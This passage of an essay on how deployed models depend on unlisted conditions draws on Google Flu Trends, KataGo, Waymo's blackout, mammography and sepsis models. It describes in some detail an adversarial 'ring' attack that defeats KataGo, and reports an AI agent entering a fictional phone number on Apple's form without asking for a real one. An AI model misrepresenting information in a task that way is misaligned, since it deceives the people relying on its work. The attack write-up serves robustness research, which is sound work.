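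Radford and colleagues saw this difficulty with CLIP, which lets anyone create a classifier by typing a list of class names. They wrote that many abilities of such models become clear only after testing. They demonstrated one hidden condition, the user's choice of labels, with 10,000 photographs of faces. They offered CLIP labels for race, gender, criminals and animals, and it gave a criminal or animal label to 35% of the pictures of children aged three to nine. When they added the label "child" and kept the model and photographs the same, the share fell to 4.3%.

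In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose testing AI agents with open-world evaluations. Such an evaluation gives an agent one long, realistic task, or a few, usually involving live services and real users. People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators read the agent's logs closely, whereas a benchmark would report an average score. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to grade automatically, and can also understate it, when an agent fails because of an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA.

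In the researchers' first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had. The logs also showed that it had entered a fictional phone number on Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and the rest to checking on Apple's decision.

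A test like this exposes the agent to conditions that nobody listed, as a silent run does for the camera. The phone number is one example, and a benchmark that recorded only whether Apple approved the app would have missed it. But the helpers remove some disturbances as they arise, so the trial shows what the agent can do with that help, and the result has to be reported with a record of the interventions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, criticise Google for omitting such details from a similar demonstration. They add that Google's harness may have been tailored to that one task.

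Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations are hard to reproduce and can't rank models. The same trial a year later might not be comparable, because the agent could find more help on the internet. A single success also shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%. To show a rate of at least 90%, the agent would have to succeed 29 times in a row, which would cost about $29,000 at the same price. This isn't a flaw in the method, which Kapoor and colleagues designed to give early warning of what agents can do at their best, but a company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how often it succeeds.

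### Tolerance for one task at a time

One reply to the objection is that nobody deploys a model for every task at once. A company can choose the task and then measure how much change the model tolerates in it. In their study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues advise practitioners to look at the measures that matter for their application instead of relying on the overall score. They also note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its own limits. Radford and colleagues likewise say that people should judge in context whether CLIP suits a purpose.

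Suppose the factory replaces its camera's model with a general one and a written instruction to reject scratched parts. The task is as definite as before, so the engineers can still write a design domain for it. They can also measure the model's tolerance to changes in conditions. They might photograph 300 known parts under the old lamp and a new one, with and without a film of detergent, and have the model classify each picture using five phrasings of the instruction. That makes 20 versions of the test and 6,000 classifications, which is a modest job. If accuracy is the same under both lamps, the engineers have a reason to relax the lamp condition for this task, at least between those two lamps.

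The general model may well pass where the old one failed, because its training data probably included dirty lenses and greasy metal. It might also handle a change in the customer's tolerance better, since the engineers could rewrite the instruction without collecting new pictures. But the measurements cover only the changes the engineers thought to try. The new system also has conditions the old one lacked. The wording of the instruction, the harness and the harness's settings all have to stay the same or within the tested variations. If the factory uses the model over the internet, the provider may replace it with a new version, and the engineers would have to repeat the measurements.

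## Does a stable, constrained setting make the list unnecessary?

If nothing in the factory ever changed, the engineers wouldn't need to know which conditions the camera's model depends on. In a research report of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer writes that complex AI algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with large amounts of data, such as chess and Go. He calls this the stable-world principle. In an interview with the company Fractal, he describes a stable situation as one in which tomorrow is likely to be the same as today. He says there is no evidence that complex models do better than simple rules in unstable situations.

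If he is right, an engineer might replace the question "What has to stay the same?" with "Is this setting stable?" The examples of a flu forecast, a board game and a fleet of driverless taxis suggest that the new question is often just as hard to answer.

### Why a simple rule can win

The principle depends on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Heuristics*, Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) define risk as a situation in which all options, consequences and probabilities are known, as in a lottery. Under uncertainty, some of them are unknown. Savage's small worlds are situations that an analyst treats as risk. Neth and Gigerenzer recommend probability theory and statistics for risk, and simple rules, called heuristics, for uncertainty.

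One such rule predicts that a customer will buy again only if they have bought something in the last nine months. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, report that this rule misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model. For a clothing firm the figures were 17% and 25%, and for an online CD shop the two methods tied. They also cite a comparison that bears more directly on stability, in which economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules for government spending, which changes slowly, and less accurate for interest rates, which are volatile. The two were about equally accurate for economic growth, which falls in between.

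Gigerenzer and his colleagues give two explanations. The first is that a simple rule adapts faster when the world changes. The second comes from a standard result about prediction error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off a model's predictions are on average over many possible training samples. Variance is how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next. Suppose a simple rule is always 0.3 too low. Its bias² is 0.09, and its variance is 0 because it isn't fitted to the sample. A flexible model may be right on average but typically miss by 0.4 in either direction, depending on its training sample. Its variance is then 0.16, so the simple rule has the smaller average squared error.

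A simple rule can beat a flexible model either because the source of the data changes or because the flexible model has high variance. More data from the same source reduces variance, so the flexible model can eventually overtake the rule, but it doesn't help if the source itself changes. Since variance is a problem even when the source stays the same, a simple rule can also win in a stable setting.

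### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the same figure after a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates were about a day old.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how they chose the search terms. They counted how often people had entered each of 50 million common queries every week since 2003. For each query, they fitted the equation

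logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of all searches, and logit(P) means ln(P / (1 − P)). They did this separately for nine regions and ranked the queries by how closely the resulting estimates followed the CDC's figures in weeks held out of the fitting. The procedure required no knowledge of flu and involved 450 million fitted models.

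The team then added the best queries together. The combined estimate was most accurate with 45 queries, all about flu or related illnesses. Nineteen of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu. Some of those were about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. Accuracy dropped steeply when the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

The final model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures in a test on 42 later weeks. But correlation doesn't detect a constant error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Almost all of the 42 weeks came from one flu season and the end of the one before. The CDC had provided no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so neither the fitting nor the test included a summer.

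Ginsberg and colleagues listed some conditions. They warned that the recall of a popular flu remedy could cause a false alarm, and that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates too high. When the swine flu pandemic began in the spring of 2009, the estimates were too low for months. The model's training data came from winter epidemics, and this one continued through the summer.

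Google responded by increasing the number of search terms to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. Google revised it in 2013 and again in 2014, and closed it in 2015.

News stories about flu, the condition Ginsberg and colleagues had listed, may explain some of these later errors, since they prompt healthy people to search. But the errors lasted longer than a news story does, and Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could lead people with the same symptoms to search more about flu. This would be concept shift, because a given number of searches would now correspond to fewer sick people. Google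 never published the full list of search terms, so outsiders couldn't confirm this explanation. If it is correct, the model depended on a condition that Google controlled and that the 2009 paper doesn't mention.

### The latest observation as a forecast

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses only one number. It predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's:

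pₜ = oₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is the prediction for week t and oₜ₋₁ is the CDC's figure for the week before. They call it the recency heuristic. From March 2007 to August 2015, this latest-observation rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Relative to the true figure, the average errors were 9% and 20%. Google's 2009 revision didn't help, since the average error in the period after it was still 0.38.

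The comparison slightly favors the rule. The CDC corrects its figures after publication, and the main test used the corrected ones, which nobody had at the time. With the first published figures, where these are available, the average errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule also can't be applied until the previous week's report comes out on Friday, while Google updated its estimates daily, and the system was meant to give earlier warning. But even projections from CDC figures three weeks old were more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

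The result supports using up-to-date data more strongly than it supports simplicity. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a regression on the same latest figure, refitting its two coefficients every week. It did as well as the rule in the main test and slightly better with the first published figures, with an average error of 0.24. In a separate comparison over different weeks, the average error was 0.486 points for Google Flu Trends alone, 0.311 for a regression on delayed CDC figures, and 0.232 for a model that combined the two and corrected for Google's recent errors. The search data did contain useful information, but someone had to keep checking it against the CDC's figures.

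Google's model also had a simple form. It summed 45 queries into one variable and, like the regression, fitted two numbers. Its complexity came from choosing those 45 queries out of 50 million. With so many candidates and so few weeks of data, some queries will follow the flu season by coincidence, as the ones about basketball did.

The rule's success depends on stability. Its error in any week is the amount the figure changed since the week before, so an average error of 0.20 means that the share of flu visits changed by an average of 0.20 points a week. A version that used the figure from the same week of the previous year had an average error of 0.73. The share was therefore quite stable from week to week but much less stable from year to year. Both the rule and Google's model relied on something staying the same, but the rule needed this for only a week.

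The rule has a short list of conditions: the CDC must publish on time and keep counting in the same way, and the epidemic mustn't change too fast. It can tolerate many other changes because the CDC supplies the right answer every week. The factory camera doesn't get the right answers unless inspectors keep checking parts, and a rule that gave each part the same label as the previous one would be useless.

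### A superhuman program and a ring of stones

Go should be the ideal case for the stable-world principle, and Gigerenzer uses it as an example. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. The rules are short and complete, and they don't change the way conditions do when a lamp ages or a supplier changes the coating.

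KataGo is a free Go program that is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then explores possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had access to the network's output for any position, but not to the network's weights.

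The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It did this by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass might affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second adversary against the repaired version.

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. It often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. Without look-ahead, the repaired KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the original version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which can take more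 than an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent.

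KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained some of its success after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

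| Defence | Attack | Look-ahead steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | Original attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
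| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was designed for, and the defended programs were usually harder to beat. The newly trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo looked 4,096 steps ahead. But none of the defences stopped a new attacker, and most of the new attacks still used a ring. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between the rings are subtle to humans and hardly affect how difficult they are to defend against. A person who has seen one ring attack can recognise the next as "something like that", as Lange's chemists recognise DNA, but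 KataGo's network apparently learned each kind of ring separately.

### Stability and coverage

The rules of Go stayed the same throughout these experiments, so a rule change can't explain KataGo's losses. The difference was in which legal positions came up. In self-play, KataGo faced an opponent that played as it did, and such an opponent rarely aims for a ring. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely remaining explanation for the weakness, since changing the network's design didn't remove it. The unlisted condition was that opponents play somewhat like KataGo.

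A world can be stable, meaning that its rules and relations stay the same, without a model having covered it. A model covers a world if it handles every state that can arise, whether or not that state appeared in training. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions. A program can check them all, so its engineers need no list of conditions on how the opponent plays. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions. A computer that had checked a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10²⁹, a negligible share. A model can cover Go only by generalising from the positions it was trained on to the rest.

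An average score can hide a gap in coverage. KataGo's developer at first started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. Losing every one of those games would have lowered KataGo's overall win rate by at most 0.08 percentage points. But an opponent who knows about the ring can create one in nearly every game.

Gigerenzer could reply that his principle is about typical performance, and KataGo does beat every human who plays in the ordinary way. He could also say that an opponent who keeps looking for new weaknesses makes the situation uncertain, since nobody knows the probabilities of that opponent's moves. Both replies are reasonable, but the second implies that we can't tell whether Go is stable just by reading its rules, because its stability also depends on whether anyone is searching for a weakness.

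Wang and colleagues note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The factory camera also has no opponent trying to fool it, so a random test set protects it fairly well until the mix of parts changes. A new detergent or a pandemic can change that mix even if no opponent does so deliberately.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. These were nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's local customers, according to Fortune (2025). Hundreds of traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped before an intersection and others in the middle of one, where other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

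A traffic light without power is an obvious condition to list, and Waymo's engineers had included it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also requests a "confirmation check" before it proceeds, presumably from the company's remote staff. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and says they had worked well in smaller outages.

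Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests from them created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. The 7,000 must be crossings rather than separate signals, since eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports that hundreds of signals were disabled. Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

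A safeguard can work well in small outages and then fail abruptly in a larger one. Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal evening, with ten requests a minute, cars get an answer almost immediately, and even at 35 a minute few would wait long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 requests every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes, even though every request is for something the system was designed to handle. Tests with one dark traffic light, or with ten, would not have revealed the problem.

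The list was therefore missing an unusual kind of condition, one about the whole fleet. It covered a dark traffic light but apparently not hundreds of them at the same time. An operational design domain usually describes the surroundings of one vehicle, and from inside one car, a citywide blackout looks much the same as a single broken light.

The blackout also weakened several safeguards at once. It switched off traffic lights and multiplied the cars' requests for confirmation just when answers mattered most. A car's last resort is to stop, which is usually safe for one car on a quiet street but blocks traffic when many cars do it at busy intersections. Police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions, so they had less time for stranded taxis, and any staff Waymo sent to move the taxis would have had to drive through the same gridlock.

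Shared causes matter here, as they did for the factory's layers of protection. If each car had a 1 in 100 chance of waiting too long for an answer, and the delays were independent, the chance of ten particular cars all being stuck at once would be 1 in 10²⁰. If the cars share a queue and a blackout, all ten being stuck at once may be close to certain.

The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from Waymo. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street, but the videos don't show why they stopped. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) attributes the account of the backlog to the company's statement. The account is plausible and unflattering to Waymo, but some of the cars may have stopped for other reasons.

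During the blackout, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It has since changed its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures, coordinate with the city and update its training for police and fire crews.

The software change should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but it adds the condition that the cars receive correct information about the outage in time. A different emergency might break that condition along with the others. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, asking what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights,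 damage the roads and disrupt the mobile network on the same day.

### Judging stability before a failure

The stable-world principle risks becoming empty in the same way as a hedged law. If we call a setting stable whenever a complex model does well in it, and unstable whenever the model fails, the principle is true by definition and we can't use it to predict failures. To predict them, an engineer needs a way to judge stability that doesn't depend on the model's success.

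Past data can provide part of the answer. The errors of 0.20 and 0.73 measure how much flu visits changed over a week and over a year. Anyone could have calculated similar errors from earlier seasons, without modeling searches, and seen that one winter's visits predict the next winter's poorly. But this calculation doesn't measure the relation between searches and illness, which Google's model relied on. Past data are also no evidence against a kind of change that hasn't happened yet. Gigerenzer's example is a turkey that is fed every day until it is killed for Thanksgiving.

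It also helps to ask who controls each part of the setting. The rules of Go stay the same because players agree on them. Google's search page stayed the same until its engineers had a reason to improve it that was unrelated to flu. Waymo decides where its taxis drive but doesn't run the power grid. In the factory, the engineers control the steel box, and the customer sets the tolerance for scratches. An engineer can usually find out who controls a condition and what might lead them to change it, even if she can't predict when they will.

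"Constrained" is similarly ambiguous. The rules of Go strictly limit each move, but they allow an enormous number of positions. A constraint is useful here if it leaves few enough kinds of cases for the model to cover. A box with a steady lamp rules out most kinds of picture the camera could take, whereas a rule that the belt carries only metal parts would rule out very few.

Some tests can reveal a lack of stability or coverage early. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer recommends testing a model on a different population from its training data, such as data from a later period, instead of on a random sample of the same data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest comparing every complex model with a simple rule. A weekly comparison with the latest-observation rule would have exposed Google's long run of overestimates. To test coverage, engineers can train an attacker. *Adversarial Policies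 Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports no known case of anyone exploiting KataGo's weakness before its own attack, although Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which looks for situations that defeat a program and doesn't require training an attacker first.

These tests can prove that a setting is unstable or that a model has gaps, but passing them doesn't prove that the setting is stable or that the model has no gaps. For example, the Go program KataGo resisted every attacker it had trained against but lost to a new one.

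The blackout suggests a check that requires less foresight, asking how many cases a safeguard can handle at once. Suppose the company runs its cameras in ten factories, and each sends pictures of 100 rejected parts a day to one central team of inspectors. The team can judge 2,000 parts a day, twice what it normally receives. If all ten factories buy from the same supplier, and a new coating makes one part in ten look unfamiliar, the team will receive about 10,000 a day. The engineers can calculate this before anything goes wrong, and the answer would be the same if the cause were a detergent, a lamp or a software update.

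## Can a broken condition be noticed if nobody listed it?

Engineers who work without a complete list of conditions have to notice when an unlisted one fails. They can monitor a deployed model's inputs, outputs and errors. Hospitals have caught failures in each of these ways, after delays ranging from weeks to years.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

Inputs and outputs are available immediately, because the software handles both. Errors are harder to count, because somebody has to supply the true answers. In the factory, an inspector can examine a part in a minute. British breast screening invites women every three years, so if a model misses a cancer, the mistake may not be discovered until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next appointment. A count of missed cancers can therefore lag by up to three years.

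Inputs and outputs can also look normal while the model is going wrong. The probability that a picture x arrives with the right answer y is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

Concept shift changes the probability of each label given the picture, and it can leave the distribution of pictures as it was. When it does, the distribution of outputs doesn't change either, because a fixed model calculates its output from the picture alone. Apart from chance variation, every chart of inputs and outputs would look the same as last month's.

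| | The right answer to each picture is the same as before | The right answer to some pictures has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures look normal | An ordinary day: no alarm, and no need for one | The customer starts to reject hairline scratches: no alarm, and the model passes parts it should reject |
| The pictures look unfamiliar | An update prints the date in the corner: an alarm, but perhaps no harm | Oil streaks on the lens resemble scratches: an alarm, and the model rejects sound parts |

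Random checks by inspectors can reveal the new tolerance quickly. Suppose the model errs on 2% of parts, and the new tolerance raises that to 7%. Inspectors check 100 randomly chosen parts a day, and the engineer investigates whenever they find six or more errors. Before the tolerance changes, she will investigate needlessly about one day in 65. When it changes, she has a 71% chance of catching it on the first day. But this works only if the inspectors know about the new tolerance. Otherwise, they will pass the same scratched parts as the model, and the first sign of trouble will be a customer complaint.

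### How well can software recognise an unfamiliar input?

Unfamiliar pictures are not always easy to detect either. Researchers call the task out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution or from somewhere else. The total variation distance between the ordinary and the new pictures, which limits how far a model's error can rise, also limits how well a detector can work:

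share of new pictures rejected ≤ share of ordinary pictures rejected + TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.10, a detector that rejects 1% of ordinary pictures can reject at most 11% of the new ones. That makes it poor at judging a single picture but much better at detecting a change across a whole day's pictures, since 1,100 rejections in 10,000 are easy to tell from the usual 100.

This limit disappears when the two distributions don't overlap, but the detector still has to learn the boundary between them, often from ordinary pictures alone. In the earlier example, half of the trillion equally likely pictures belonged to the training distribution. A detector trained on 10,000 pictures from that half must accept nearly all the rest of it. It has no information that separates those remaining pictures from the other half, so it will accept nearly all of the other half too.

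Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, used PAC learning theory to study the problem. In their setting, some test inputs belong to classes that were absent from training, such as a burr photographed by an inspection camera whose model was trained only on scratches. They found a condition the problem must meet to be learnable, and used it to prove that no method can learn the task in several scenarios. They also point out that some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice. For instance, an engineer might know that any foreign object on her conveyor belt will be far larger than a part, which makes her problem easier than the general one.

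In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) say that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and they consider the existing theory very pessimistic. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every problem of a given type, while non-uniform learnability allows the number to vary from problem to problem. Under this weaker standard, several of the negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri supply algorithms for the cases that can be learned. The weaker standard has a drawback for an engineer, who may know that some number of pictures is enough without knowing whether her factory needs ten thousand or ten million.

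### A software upgrade in Scotland

In breast screening in north-east Scotland, a change in a model's outputs revealed a condition that nobody had been monitoring. Researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial AI program called Mia on old mammograms (breast X-rays) from 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. The program did not affect the women's care, because human readers had already decided whom to recall for further tests. Mia scores each woman's images from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches a threshold.

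At the threshold its maker had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Yet Mia was good at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but many more women can be recalled.

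Mia's maker had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including an older model from the company that made the Scottish machines. It had not evaluated Mia on the model used in Scotland, so it used some of the local data to set a new threshold. The researchers then saw that the recall rate jumped at a particular date on four of the five machines. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, had no upgrade during the study.

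| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with the first local threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The broken condition was that the machines keep processing images in the same way. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have altered the images, but the human readers did no worse afterwards. Mia's recall rate jumped, and anyone can calculate that rate without knowing which women have cancer. The researchers saw the jump years later because they were studying old images, but anyone charting the recall rate of a live system could have seen it within a month. In one month after the upgrade, Mia would have recalled 86 of 223 women, compared with 29 at its highest monthly rate before the upgrade.

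To repair the model, Mia's maker had to set a separate threshold for each software version, which required images from women known to have cancer. Screening had found cancer in only 0.8% of all the women, and so few of these cases had been imaged on the upgraded machines that the researchers had to supply 35 more. With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women whose images had not been used for calibration and found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected among them. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261.

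A longer list might have helped, because change control would then have required a test before the upgrade. The factory table includes an update that sharpens every picture, and somebody could have written the same entry for mammography machines. But the human readers had no reason to think that the upgrade mattered, and they could not have learned from the entry itself that recalls would triple.

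A chart of recalls can also miss a failure. Suppose an upgrade had instead made small tumours fainter, so that Mia found 80% of cancers rather than 91%, while its overall recall rate barely changed. The Scottish service found about 150 cancers a year. Even if every missed cancer came to light immediately, the service would need roughly six months to have a 90% chance of noticing the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Because it can take three years to learn whether a cancer was missed, the service would need much longer than that.

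A similar problem appeared in a later evaluation of a different product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five services of the National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without letting it influence care. This silent run revealed a distribution shift, and the system needed a new threshold because the one set on the earlier data did not work at every new site.

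### Sepsis alerts before and during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

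An independent check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), found a much lower AUC of 0.63. It examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received antibiotics in time, so for most of the others the alert gave doctors little new information.

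It may be that no condition changed after the model was installed. Part of the difference came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model can look accurate by following the doctor's judgement.

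Drift monitoring would probably not have revealed any of this, because a model that performs badly from the first day also performs badly during the reference period. Hospital researchers found the problem by counting errors against their own definition, and published the result about three years after the model's release. A longer list could have helped a great deal here, because an entry such as "This hospital defines sepsis the same way the developer did" would have prompted someone to compare the definitions before anyone installed the model. This condition corresponds to the factory's condition that all inspectors use one standard.

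The pandemic then brought a change that everybody could see. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) covers the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Over the same period, the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

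The percentage rose partly because hospitals were emptier. If the number of alerts had remained at 953 and only patients without alerts had stayed away, the percentage would have risen from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so these figures can't establish whether those alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker on average and COVID-19 can cause organ failure. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, since hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis.

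Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. A weekly chart might have helped slightly. Across the 24 hospitals, the weekly share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10% through the week of the first case, then rose to 11%, 15% and 21%. The stability index would have been a weak warning. Its value, calculated from the shares of patients with and without alerts, is only about 0.10, the conventional upper limit for "little change", although the share with alerts had more than doubled.

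Listing the condition "no new disease resembles sepsis" wouldn't have helped the hospitals much. By April 2020 they knew there was a new disease, but they didn't know how it would affect the alerts until they watched them.

### A second version with local thresholds

Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that Epic trains on each hospital's data, using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address two of the suspected causes of the earlier failure, the mismatched definition and the poor fit to local patients.

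*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched it on. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table gives the new version's results when each health system sets its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

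| Health system | AUC | Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds range from 14 to 37, even though all four hospitals had adjusted the model to their own past patients. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital can't tell from an AUC measured elsewhere how useful its own alerts will be.

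The new version also has a written condition that some hospitals can meet more often than others. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them. At Emory the proportion was 10%. The researchers excluded such patients from the figures in the table.

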